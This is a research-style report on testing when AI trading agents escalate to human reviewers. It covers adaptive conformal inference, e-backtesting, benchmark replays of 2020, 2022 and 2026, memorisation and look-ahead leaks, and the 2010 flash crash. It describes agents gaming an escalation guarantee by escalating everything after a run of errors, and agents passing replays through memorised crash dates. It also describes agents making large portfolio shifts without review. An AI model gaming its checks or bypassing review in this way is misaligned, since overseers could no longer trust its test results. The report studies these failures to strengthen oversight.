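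*SHIFT-JEV* also shows that a threshold based on few cases can be unreliable. After training the models on new conditions, the researchers used 160 cases to certify a threshold for each condition. In the one run they analysed, the smaller model's error rate was 11.6% even on familiar data, above the 10% target. On a set of financial-news posts, it answered only about five of 400 cases and got two of them wrong.

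### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach adjusts the agent's caution after every outcome, without using regimes. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to turn a single forecast into a range. A 90% range is wide enough to have covered about 90% of those errors. This works if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When volatility jumps, this assumption fails and the range is too narrow.

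Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the width respond to mistakes. Let α be the target miss rate, α_t the miss rate used to set the range on day t, and err_t equal to 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it did not. The update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. With a 10% target miss rate, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each success raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

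A bank could use this by having the agent calculate a range for the loss on each proposed trade and escalate if the top of the range exceeded the loss limit. After a miss, the range would widen and more trades would go to a human.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of individual shares. They made forecasts with a GARCH model fitted to the previous 1,250 trading days and aimed to cover 90% of outcomes. They examined 12 shares and focused on four for which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage on all four as close to 90% as would be expected from chance variation alone, and it also performed well on the other eight.

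The good results depended on dividing each forecast error by the forecast volatility. Without that step, coverage varied much more, because an error that is large in a calm market is ordinary in a turbulent one. A bank should likewise divide its agent's errors by the volatility it expected at the time.

This test could have missed a failure as short as the 2020 crash, because Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over windows of about two years. If the ranges had covered only half the outcomes during a 23-day crash, the two-year figure would have fallen by less than two percentage points, which is within the normal variation for a method that works.

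### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target whatever the market does. Over T days, the two can differ by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T),

where α₁ is the starting value. For an agent with a 1% target, a starting value of 1% and a step size of 0.005, this comes to 199/T. After one year of 250 days, the limit is 80 percentage points, so the guarantee has no practical value. To bring it down to one point would take 19,900 days, or about 80 years.

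That limit is a worst case, and the method normally does better. A larger step also tightens the limit. With γ at 0.05, the limit would fall to one percentage point in about eight years, but a single miss would then push α_t from 1% to below zero, making the range infinite and forcing the agent to escalate everything.

With the smaller step, three misses in a row are enough to make α_t negative, lowering it from 0.01 to −0.00485. Each later day adds only 0.00005, so the agent would escalate everything for the next 97 trading days. The method counts each of those days as a success, because an infinite range always contains the outcome. The proof depends on the fact that no further miss can occur while α_t is negative, so α_t can only rise.

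An agent can therefore meet the target by escalating everything after a run of errors. Suppose it acts alone on only 100 of 1,000 days and makes ten errors on those days. Its miss rate over all 1,000 days is 1%, but its exception rate, which counts only solo decisions, is 10%. Updating α_t only after solo decisions wouldn't fix this, because once the agent began to escalate everything, α_t would stop changing and the agent would keep escalating. The bank would need shadow outcomes or human audits to decide when the agent may act alone again.

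The guarantee also does not cover any particular regime. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee because it applies only on average over the whole stream of data. Gibbs and Candès also analyse a market with hidden regimes and note that the miss rate within a regime can stay above or below the target even when the average is right. Too many misses in a crisis can then offset too few in calm years, as happened with the banks' pooled exception counts in 2007–2009.

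The method also needs each outcome before the next decision. Gibbs and Candès name delayed outcomes as an open problem. If a bank learned the result of each trade 20 trading days later, its agent would make 20 daily decisions in a crash before the first loss changed the threshold.

Some trade-off between errors and needless escalations may be unavoidable. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a learner that receives ordinary cases mixed with unusual ones inserted by an adversary. Abstentions count as errors only on the ordinary cases. They prove that on some simple problems, every learner must expect at least T^a/32 wrong answers or at least T^(1 − a)/2 needless abstentions over T cases, for any a between 0 and 1. With 10,000 cases and a equal to 1/2, the learner must expect at least three wrong answers or at least 50 needless abstentions.

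Yu and Blanchard also give a method that keeps both kinds of error growing more slowly than the number of cases, even when the learner sees the right answer only if it acts. An agent that escalates is in a similar position. But their model assumes that the rule linking each case to its right answer never changes, and that rule may change in a new market regime.

### Checking the agent every day with e-backtesting

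A bank that tests its agent only at the end of the year may discover a failure months after the crisis that caused it. But testing more often produces more false alarms. If the bank ran an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate every quarter, it would reject an accurate agent in 18.5% of years (1 − 0.95⁴).

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, proposed a test that a bank can check every day without this problem. It works like a series of bets against the risk forecasts, in which the tester starts with one unit of money and stakes a share λ of it on each day's result. If the forecasts are adequate, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money is unlikely to grow much. If it does grow a lot, the forecasts are probably too low.

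Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), a later version of the paper, gives the bet for VaR. For a promised exception rate of 1%, a bet pays 100 times the stake if there is an exception and nothing otherwise. The money after day t is

M_t = (1 − λ_t + λ_t × X_t) × M_(t−1),

where X_t is 100 on an exception day and 0 on any other. With λ at 0.02, a day without an exception multiplies the money by 0.98 and an exception multiplies it by 2.98. If the true exception rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 2.98 = 1, so the bet is fair.

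The bank can apply this to the hedging agent's solo decisions. On days when the agent escalates, the bank places no bet, so the money stays the same.

| What happens | Multiplier | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 19 solo decisions without an exception | 0.98¹⁹ = 0.68 | 0.68 |
| An exception | 2.98 | 2.03 |
| Four days on which the agent escalates | 1 | 2.03 |
| Five solo decisions without an exception | 0.98⁵ = 0.90 | 1.84 |
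| An exception | 2.98 | 5.47 |
| Three solo decisions without an exception | 0.98³ = 0.94 | 5.15 |
| An exception | 2.98 | 15.34 |

If every solo decision carried a risk of at most 1%, the chance of the money ever reaching 10 would be at most 1 in 10, and of it ever reaching 20 at most 1 in 20, however often the bank looked. This follows from Ville's inequality, a result about bets that do not favour the gambler. Wang and colleagues suggest 2, 5 and 10 as levels of minor, substantial and strong evidence. Wang, one of the three authors, proposes turning such levels into coloured zones, from green for no action to red for rejection.

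In the example, the money passes 10 on the 34th day, though three exceptions would still leave the agent in the green zone of the annual Basel count. Being able to check every day weakens the evidence. If the bank had planned in advance to test exactly those 30 solo decisions, the three exceptions would have been much stronger evidence, because an agent with a 1% exception rate would have that many only 0.3% of the time.

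E-backtesting suits an agent because it penalises too many exceptions but not too few, so a careful agent passes. It assumes only that the risk was at most 1% given what was known before each decision, so days need not be independent. The bank can also test the agent's own risk estimates by setting the payout for an exception at 1/r times the stake, where r is the agent's stated risk for that decision. An exception on a decision with a stated risk of 0.2% would then pay 500 times the stake.

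A long calm period can hide a later failure here too. After 250 solo decisions without an exception, the money would be down to 0.0064, and it would take seven exceptions in quick succession to bring it above 10. The bank can avoid this by keeping a separate account for each regime and betting from it only on days labelled as that regime in the morning. In a 23-day crash with a solo decision every day, a crisis account would end at about 5.8 after two exceptions and 17.7 after three.

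Even so, the test would miss moderate failures. If the agent's true exception rate in the crash were 3%, it would have two or more exceptions only about 15% of the time. A better stake would not solve this, because 0.02 is already close to the best fixed choice for detecting a 3% rate. An account that stays low doesn't show that the agent is well calibrated, since there may have been too few decisions to reveal a problem.

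The method can also account for the size of losses by testing expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the VaR. Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% VaR of $200,000 and an expected shortfall of $250,000. A loss of $210,000 would pay 8 times the stake, and a loss of $300,000 would pay 80 times. Wang describes a test on daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite share index from 2005 to 2021. Forecasts that assumed normally distributed surprises failed within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. Forecasts that allowed for more extreme losses took longer to fail, and the only one that did not fail was a deliberately cautious forecast set 10% above the best of these.

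This version needs forecasts of both VaR and expected shortfall. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for a VaR forecast, but makes stronger assumptions about how losses behave. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, examine how many observations a tester needs to detect a given understatement of expected shortfall. A bank should do a similar calculation for its agent before treating an account that has not grown as reassuring.

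### When confidence stops being a useful signal

Recent experiments show that an agent's confidence may not fall when its decisions get worse, as most of these methods assume it does. In *SHIFT-JEV*, the smaller model's accuracy before any extra training fell from 73% on familiar data to 18% on bank customers' messages and 28% on financial-news posts. The average gaps between its confidence and its accuracy were 47 and 58 points. Even after training, 30% to 60% of the answers in its most confident 5% were wrong on these two sets, so no threshold could have made it both safe and useful there.

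The researchers also removed the correct option from some questions, leaving only wrong answers. The full system still answered about 60% of these questions. A trading agent might face a similar situation if every trade available to it were bad.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in 16 models that classify satellite images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models were so confident that a rule for abstaining at low confidence let them answer nearly everything. Two standard corrections did not fix this. A third roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Similarly, a bank that corrected its agent's calibration for a crisis could make it worse in normal markets.

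Ranges can fail in the same way as confidence. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method's ranges were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the conformal methods achieved about 95% coverage or more on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, the 11 methods that always gave a range covered only 40% to 75% of outcomes on average.

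The twelfth method could abstain, and did so on 85% of the hard cases. On the rest, its ranges usually contained close to 95% of the true values, but on the concrete data they contained only 67% of the few values it did predict. It also can't detect when familiar inputs start to lead to different outcomes, as happened in March 2020, when government bonds fell along with shares.

Lawal and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.04) between how well settings worked on familiar data and how well they worked under a hard shift. A bank that picks its agent's threshold by comparing results from calm years may therefore learn little about which threshold is best in a crisis.

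These experiments used text, images and engineering data, so they don't show how often a trading agent would fail in this way. Confidence can also still be useful under a shift. In *SHIFT-JEV*, extra training and a simple rescaling of the probabilities reduced the average calibration error on shifted data from 29 to 9 points for the smaller model, and from 18 to 8 for the larger one. But a bank would be unwise to rely on confidence alone to decide when its agent escalates. It can add triggers that don't depend on confidence, such as a jump in the VIX or a change in the agent's mix of trades.

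Disagreement between models is another possible trigger. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train a system to imitate an expert and keep several alternative policies that fit the same training data equally well. The system stops the first time an alternative disagrees with its choice. They require it to stop rarely in familiar conditions and, in new ones, to perform about as well as the expert until it stops.

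Goel and colleagues prove that a small number of alternatives is enough, however long the task. Their method needs examples of the situations the expert encounters in the new conditions, but not the expert's actions. On a trading desk, that would mean recording the market conditions experienced traders faced after the regime changed, and there would be hardly any such examples in the first days of a crisis.

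## Replaying 2020, 2022 and 2026 to AI trading agents

A bank can't wait for the next crash to learn whether its agent escalates in time, so it will want to test the agent on past crashes. A historical replay feeds an agent recorded prices and news as if they were arriving live. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) replayed three US stock markets to six language models: the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Its benchmark, rta-bench-1, measures trading and gives agents no way to escalate, but it is still useful here because it records how agents behaved in a crash and measures several ways in which a replay can mislead.

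### How rta-bench-1 works

The benchmark covers 56 large US companies over 253 trading days in 2020, 251 in 2022 and 217 in 2026, up to 11 November. An agent starts with $100,000 and makes decisions after every fifth close. It receives a prompt containing the state of the market, its positions, and prices and recent headlines for each stock, and replies with a list of orders. It can hold up to ten stocks and keeps the rest of its money in cash. Orders fill at the next morning's opening price and incur trading costs.

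The agent receives only headlines that came out before the close at which it decides. Each period has a named version, which shows the real companies and dates, and a hidden version, in which companies become S01, S02 and so on, dates become day numbers, and prices start at 100. The six models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. These four companies say the models' training data ends between December 2023 and June 2026, so all six may have read about 2020 and 2022.

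Wang analysed 91 runs, 48 hidden and 43 named. The agent's choice of stocks did not earn significantly more in any run than its exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as growth stocks, would have earned alone.

### Selling near the bottom in 2020

In the hidden runs, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February 2020. They held 14% in stocks at the low on 23 March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The market lost a third of its value in the crash, so it had to rise by half to recover. A 50% rise adds about 35% to a portfolio with 69% in stocks, but only 7% to one with 14%.

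Reading the news did not help the agents exit the market sooner. In six pairs of runs from the peak to the low, agents lost 16.6% with headlines and 15.9% without them, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

The agents turned mostly invested portfolios into mostly cash in four or five decisions, without asking a human. A bank would want a person to review a change that large, but the benchmark's reply format didn't allow agents to request a review. They could only place orders or send an empty list, which kept all their positions.

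The agents sold after prices had already fallen. If an agent decides when to escalate in the same way, it will first escalate after its first large losses. The agents were also slow to buy again, and an agent equally slow to regain confidence would send its reviewers needless escalations for months. But selling differs from escalating, because an agent might sell when it is sure that prices will fall further and escalate only when it is unsure. Selling in March 2020 also wasn't necessarily a mistake given what anyone knew at the time. The benchmark results are a reason to test escalation in a crash, but they can't be used to estimate how the test would turn out.

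### News that arrives too early

Look-ahead can enter a replay through badly timed data. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with the 16:00 closing price. Wang measured the effect on the 2026 data with a simple rule: buy a stock for one day after a headline about strong earnings or a raised outlook, and short it after a headline about weak earnings or a lowered outlook.

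| | Headlines matched by date, trades priced from the close | Headlines shown at publication time, trades priced from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per trade | +32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
| Result for the 178 headlines published after the close | +103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

A basis point is 0.01%. The rule looked profitable in the first version only because it traded on evening news at that afternoon's price.

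An escalation backtest can also give the agent information too early. Suppose a company announces a fraud investigation at 17:00. If the agent receives the announcement with the data for the 16:00 close, it may escalate a purchase it would otherwise have made. A backtest that measures losses from the close would then credit the agent with avoiding any overnight fall in the share price.

Giving an agent news early doesn't always improve its backtest results. When Wang gave two of the models headlines matched by date but still filled their orders at the next open, the models earned no more than before, because the opening price already reflected the evening's news. They also took more risk, with a worst five-day loss that was 1.1 percentage points larger on average.

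To detect leaks, rta-bench-1 picks a day, replaces all later prices and headlines with random ones, and rebuilds the agent's prompts up to that day. If any of these prompts changes, it must have contained later data. Wang tested this check by planting four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, 48 leaks in total. The original check used fixed days and missed 12 leaks, all in 2026, because the agent made no decisions on the three days it used in that period. When the check used the agent's decision days instead, it caught all 48.

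### Models that remember what happened

Even if the data are clean, the model may have learned about the period in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6's guesses for 2022 also correlated well with the real moves (0.52), but those of the small Llama 3.2 3B did not (0.06).

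This memory did not make the agents better at picking stocks. With real names, they mostly just held more stock, and GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts did not improve. But memory may matter more for judging danger, which an agent must do to decide when to escalate.

A companion study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), gave agents 409 cases in which a stock had fallen by at least 3% on bad news. The agents estimated the probability that the stock would close at least 10% below the next day's opening price at least once in the following 20 trading days. An agent needs a similar risk estimate to decide whether to escalate. The table shows how well the estimates for the 2020 cases separated the stocks that fell further from those that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

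| Agent | Names and dates shown | Names and dates hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning in four steps | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one step | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning in four steps | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Both models seem fairly good at predicting further falls when they are given names, but they are close to guessing when names are hidden. Over all three periods, no agent scored above 0.58 with names hidden, while ranking the cases by the size of the first day's fall scored 0.56.

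Part of the gap could be legitimate, because a company's name also indicates its type of business. In March 2020, anyone who knew that a stock belonged to a cruise line had good reason to expect more trouble. Wang still doubts that the higher scores would carry over to new cases, since a model given the name of a company whose stock fell that spring may also recall how much further it fell.

A date can have a similar effect. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data and counted how often they predicted that the market would fall. One version hid the date and another added it to the same data. For all six 2026-generation models, adding the date significantly widened the gap in pessimism between crisis months, such as March 2020, and calm ones.

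Jia then gave the snapshots false dates, five and a half years from the real ones, and the pessimism followed the false dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by their false dates than by their true ones. An agent that responds to dates this way might escalate because its prompt contains "March 2020", whatever the market is doing.

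Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which a model reading earnings calls from 2019 named Covid-19 as a risk, even when told to disregard later events. *The Memorization Problem*, also covered in the survey, found that models could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) therefore proposes measuring the bias instead of trying to remove it, by testing whether a model's forecasts depend on how well it recalls the outcome.

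### One run is not enough

In Wang's benchmark, when only the random seed changed, the returns from two runs of the same model in the same period differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. Runs repeated with the same seed still differed by an average of 5.4 points, partly because the seed fixes the aliases in the hidden version but not the model's answers, and partly because Wang had made small changes to the code in between.

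Escalations would probably also vary from run to run. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of escalating each of five decisions in a crash, independently of the others. It would escalate all five in 8% of runs and two or fewer in 32%. A bank might therefore judge the same agent very careful after one run and reckless after the next. Twenty runs would bring the estimate to within about ten points of 60%.

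However, more runs can't make up for having few crashes to test on. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that repeating a run does not create a new market history. Twenty runs through March 2020 would show precisely how the agent responds to those few weeks, but not whether it would respond the same way to a different crisis.

### What other studies of trading agents cover

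Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies published between 2022 and 2026, 14 of which they could assess for results in different market periods. Only four reported separate results for at least two defined periods, the review's minimum standard. Of ten studies with real prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. None fully documented when each kind of information became available or which models might have remembered the test period. The reviewers chose the studies to compare different designs, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

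*Agentic Trading*, a larger review by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), makes the field's handling of time look better. Studies of 50 out of 80 trading systems reported a test period that came after the training period. But this is a much weaker requirement than the one Xu and colleagues applied, because a study can split its data correctly and still use a language model that has read about the test period.

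*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) found that most evaluations cover six to twelve months in a single market regime. TradingAgents reported extraordinarily high returns relative to its risk, but it was tested over only three months in early 2024, when the stocks it traded were rising. FinMem reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares, but lost 22% when other researchers retested it over a slightly different period and included trading costs. If a small change of dates and the inclusion of costs can reverse a trading result, a bank should be equally wary of an escalation rate measured in one favourable period.

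Live tests avoid leaks because an agent can't have read about a trading day that hasn't happened yet. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) had agents trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies every day in real time. The results cover two months in which Tesla, one of the stocks, rose by 47%. Each day, an agent could buy, sell or hold, and holding could mean that it had no strong view or that it was uncertain. A bank interested in escalation would need to distinguish the two.

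Live tests also can't be repeated. As Wang notes, a model released next year can never trade on the days when earlier models competed. Researchers can't schedule a crash either, so a live test may run for years before it includes one.

### Building an escalation replay

A bank could build a test of escalation from rta-bench-1's parts. It would first change the reply format so that the agent could either place orders or escalate with a reason. In either case, the agent would have to state its proposed orders and the risk that they would lead to a loss beyond an agreed limit before the next decision. The bank would also tell the agent how much a breach costs compared with a review. It could then compare the stated risks with actual and shadow outcomes, as it would for the hedging agent.

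An agent that decides after every fifth market close makes only four or five decisions between the peak and the low of the 2020 crash, compared with 23 if it decided daily. Daily decisions would let the bank see on which day the agent began to escalate, though they would still all come from a single crash.

The bank should also give every version of the test the same situations. Wang's agents held more stock when they knew the names, so an agent that sees the names would enter the crash with a riskier portfolio and might be right to escalate more often. To prevent this, the bank can record the prompts from one run and reuse them. The hidden version would contain the same positions, prices and headlines with the identifying details removed. Any difference in the escalation rate would then come from those details or from chance. Reusing prompts also makes it easy to ask for each decision 20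 times or more.

A few versions would separate the main influences on the agent:

- One shows the real names and dates.
- One hides both.
- One hides the names and adds a false date, so that a calm week carries the date of a crash or the reverse.
- One removes the market summary.

The last version is necessary because rta-bench-1's prompt includes a label, such as "risk-off", that ordinary code assigns to the market. An agent that escalated whenever it saw "risk-off" might do well without assessing risk itself. Agents seem to follow such cues. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the label was "uncertain" or "risk-off", the share of its money in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 points. A bank might be happy with an agent that reliably follows a good label, but the bank should know that it is relying on the label. "Escalate when the label is risk-off" would also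 be a natural reference rule.

Before comparing any results, the bank should plant some leaks and run the leak check on every decision day. One planted leak should be a market label calculated with later data, like the smoothed probabilities described earlier.

Reusing recorded prompts tests only single decisions, so the bank would also need some complete replays, in which each decision affects the next portfolio. The bank must choose what happens in these replays after an escalation. The simplest choice is to keep the portfolio unchanged, as rta-bench-1 does when a model fails to reply. But an agent that escalated throughout the 2020 crash with 69% in stocks would then lose about 23%, even if every escalation was correct. If the replay instead carried out the agent's proposals, the loss might be much smaller. The bank should report both results without treating either as the value of human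 review.

Real reviewers also do things that a replay leaves out. In the live trading system *AllPath*, the human operator rejected two of the agent's proposed rule changes that had passed every automatic check, both times over a disagreement about the market. The operator also found that four trading strategies had gone unmonitored for days, with their stop-losses inactive, while every screen showed them as normal. A replay wouldn't have revealed this fault because the fault was in the live system, not the market data.

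### How memory could earn an undeserved pass

Suppose a bank replays 2020 to the hedging agent with real names and dates, and the agent remembers the crash. It acts alone on most days until 19 February, then escalates every decision from 20 February until the market recovers. This agent does extremely well on almost every measure so far. It has no exceptions during the crash, and it beats the earlier reference rule based on the VIX, which would not have started escalating until 28 February.

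The bank should be suspicious of an escalation on the morning of 20 February, because the market had just closed at its highest level. An escalation that only later events can justify is needless, even if it happens to avoid a disaster.

Comparing versions of the replay can expose the problem. The table gives invented escalation rates for two agents. The first three rows cover the six trading days from 20 to 27 February 2020, and the last row covers six calm days from 2017.

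| What the agent receives | Agent that remembers the crash | Agent that judges the market |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020, with names and dates | 100% | 50% |
| February 2020, with both hidden | 15% | 45% |
| February 2020, with names hidden and a 2017 date | 10% | 45% |
| Calm days from 2017, with names hidden and a February 2020 date | 70% | 5% |

The first agent escalates because of the date and hardly reacts to the market, though it looks better than the second if the bank runs only the named version. The second agent reacts to the market in much the same way whatever the date. It does slightly better with names, perhaps because they contain useful information about the companies. The false dates work only if the bank also masks the headlines, since a mention of Covid-19 would reveal the real period.

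The first agent's behaviour with names and dates hidden is the better guide to how it would act in the next crisis, because that crisis can't be in its training data. If it faced six decisions and escalated only 15% of them, it would carry out about five without human review. If each of those five had a 20% chance of breaching the loss limit, the bank should expect one breach on average. On the cost scale used earlier, that breach would cost 100, while reviewing all five decisions would cost five.

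### Testing on a crash the model has never read about

An agent that does well in the hidden version may still be relying on memory. Few markets have fallen by a third in 23 trading days, and Wang warns that a model may recognise a famous crash from the price moves alone. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage portfolios, found that agents still had an advantage in the period before their training cutoff when the dates were hidden. Jia likewise treats hiding the dates as removing a cue for recall while leaving the model's knowledge in place.

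The safest evidence therefore comes from markets after the model's training data end, but that date is uncertain. Jia compared the date when each model stopped recalling market outcomes with the cutoff its developer had published. Of the seven models with a published cutoff, five stopped before it, by up to eight months, one stopped at the cutoff, and one stopped a month after it. A bank should leave a margin of a few months after the published cutoff before it treats a period as new to the model.

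This leaves little market turbulence on which to test most current models. The 2026 period in rta-bench-1 includes a sell-off in March, after the official cutoff of five of the six models. But the fund Wang used to track the S&P 500 fell at most 8.9% from a peak that year, compared with 33.7% in 2020, so March 2026 is only a mild test of whether an agent escalates sensibly.

Comparing escalation rates before and after the cutoff doesn't settle whether an agent relied on memory either. Xu and colleagues note that the market also changes between the two periods, so a worse result after the cutoff does not by itself prove that the earlier result came from memory. If an agent escalated well in 2020 but badly in March 2026, it might have remembered the first episode, or the second might have given less warning.

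Some researchers instead train models only on text published before a given date. Ren and colleagues describe a series with a separate model for each year. A bank could run the 2020 test on a model trained only on text up to the end of 2019, which would not include the outcome. However, the bank would not learn how its own agent escalates, because the test uses a different model.

A more practical step is to preserve the agent before the next crisis. A bank that runs its own copy of a model can store it with its instructions and settings, and record all incoming market data. After a crash, the bank could replay those weeks to the stored agent repeatedly, with different random seeds and escalation rules, and the model's training data could not include accounts of them. A bank that uses a model through another company's servers can do this only if that company keeps the old version available.

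## The 2010 flash crash: what a replay cannot show

A historical replay assumes that prices would have moved the same way whatever the agent did. That is close enough to true for a small hedge in a busy market. But on 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, then recovered after the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The recorded prices can't show what would have happened if the exchange had stopped trading earlier, later or not at all.

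### A sale that followed volume and ignored price

The main account of the crash is a September 2010 joint report by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Shares had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold them to limit its losses if the shares it owned fell further, much as the hedging agent would.

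An automated program carried out the sale, with a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had traded in that minute, the target would be 1,800 contracts, and it would double if volume doubled.

Selling faster when volume rises works if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high volume did not mean that. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth among themselves. This trading added to the volume, so the program sold faster.

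| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell contracts they had bought, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange, CME, automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then recover |
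| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). This gave buyers time to return. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next few minutes.

The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. For that sale it combined manual orders with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May 2010 its program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The program had no rule for stopping to ask a human when the price moved sharply, which an AI agent would also need, even though the program was far simpler than an agent.

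### Why the cause matters for a replay

The exchange, CME Group (2010), disputed the emphasis on this sale. It said the 75,000 contracts were legitimate hedging and made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling. It also said the market had turned pessimistic well before the sale began. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports a finding by the data company Nanex that the program sold "on the offer", meaning it waited for buyers to accept its price, and so did not push the market down.

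High-frequency traders are another possible cause, but Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the most active of them did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In 2015, the US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of manipulating the E-mini market. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his software placed large sell orders a few steps above the market price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to buy. On the days the complaint used as examples, Sarao cancelled over 99% of these orders on average. Filler and Markham (2015), in *The Flash Crash Case Against Sarao*, asked whether the CFTC would win. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea did not settle how much the fake orders had contributed to the crash.

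Suppose the fund's program had handed the sale to a human at 2:40, and the human had stopped it. If the sale was overwhelming the buyers, this might have prevented most of the fall. If Nanex was right, or if the market was falling because of bad news, stopping the sale would have changed little. The recorded prices are the same in all three cases, so a replay can't show which one is true.

The effect of the pause is uncertain too. CME Group pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while the stock market, which had no such pause, kept falling. This is good evidence that the pause helped, but it isn't conclusive, because individual shares had problems of their own that afternoon and CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard.

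A replay without the pause would still show prices recovering after 2:45:33, as if the pause had made no difference. But *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a study that attributed 95% of trading at the peak of the crash to traders reacting to other trades. If that figure is roughly right, removing the pause would have changed most of what followed.

Whether a replay is reliable depends on the size of the agent's order relative to the orders available to fill it, which can change greatly within a day. According to the joint report, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained just before the pause, less than 1% of the number early that day. An order to sell 200 contracts would have used up less than 0.2% of the buy orders in the morning but almost a fifth of them at 2:45. A bank should therefore compare each of its agent's orders with the orders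 available at that moment, and treat the replay as unreliable wherever the share is large, which will mostly be in crises.

### Which kinds of human oversight a bank can replay

In *READY or Not*, how to test a rule for involving humans depends on whether the human's intervention changes what the agent does next. If a human only accepts or takes over finished work, as in the paper's hospital audits, researchers can score many rules on the same saved runs. If the intervention changes the agent's later actions, they have to run the agent again under each rule or simulate the result.

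A trading desk has both kinds of oversight, and there it also helps to distinguish interventions that change only the agent's later decisions from those that also move the market.

| What the human does | What it changes | How the bank can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the agent's finished report on the day's losses | Whether the desk files the report | Score saved reports |
| Approves or rejects a small one-day hedge | The result of that hedge | Reprice saved proposals |
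| Rejects a hedge that the desk would have kept for a week | The portfolio the agent starts with the next day | Rerun the agent on recorded prices |
| Tells the agent to hedge with a different contract | The agent's later proposals | Rerun the agent on recorded prices |
| Stops a very large sale halfway | The portfolio and the market price | Simulate the market |
| Switches off all the bank's agents in a panic | Portfolios, prices and perhaps other firms' decisions | Simulate the market |

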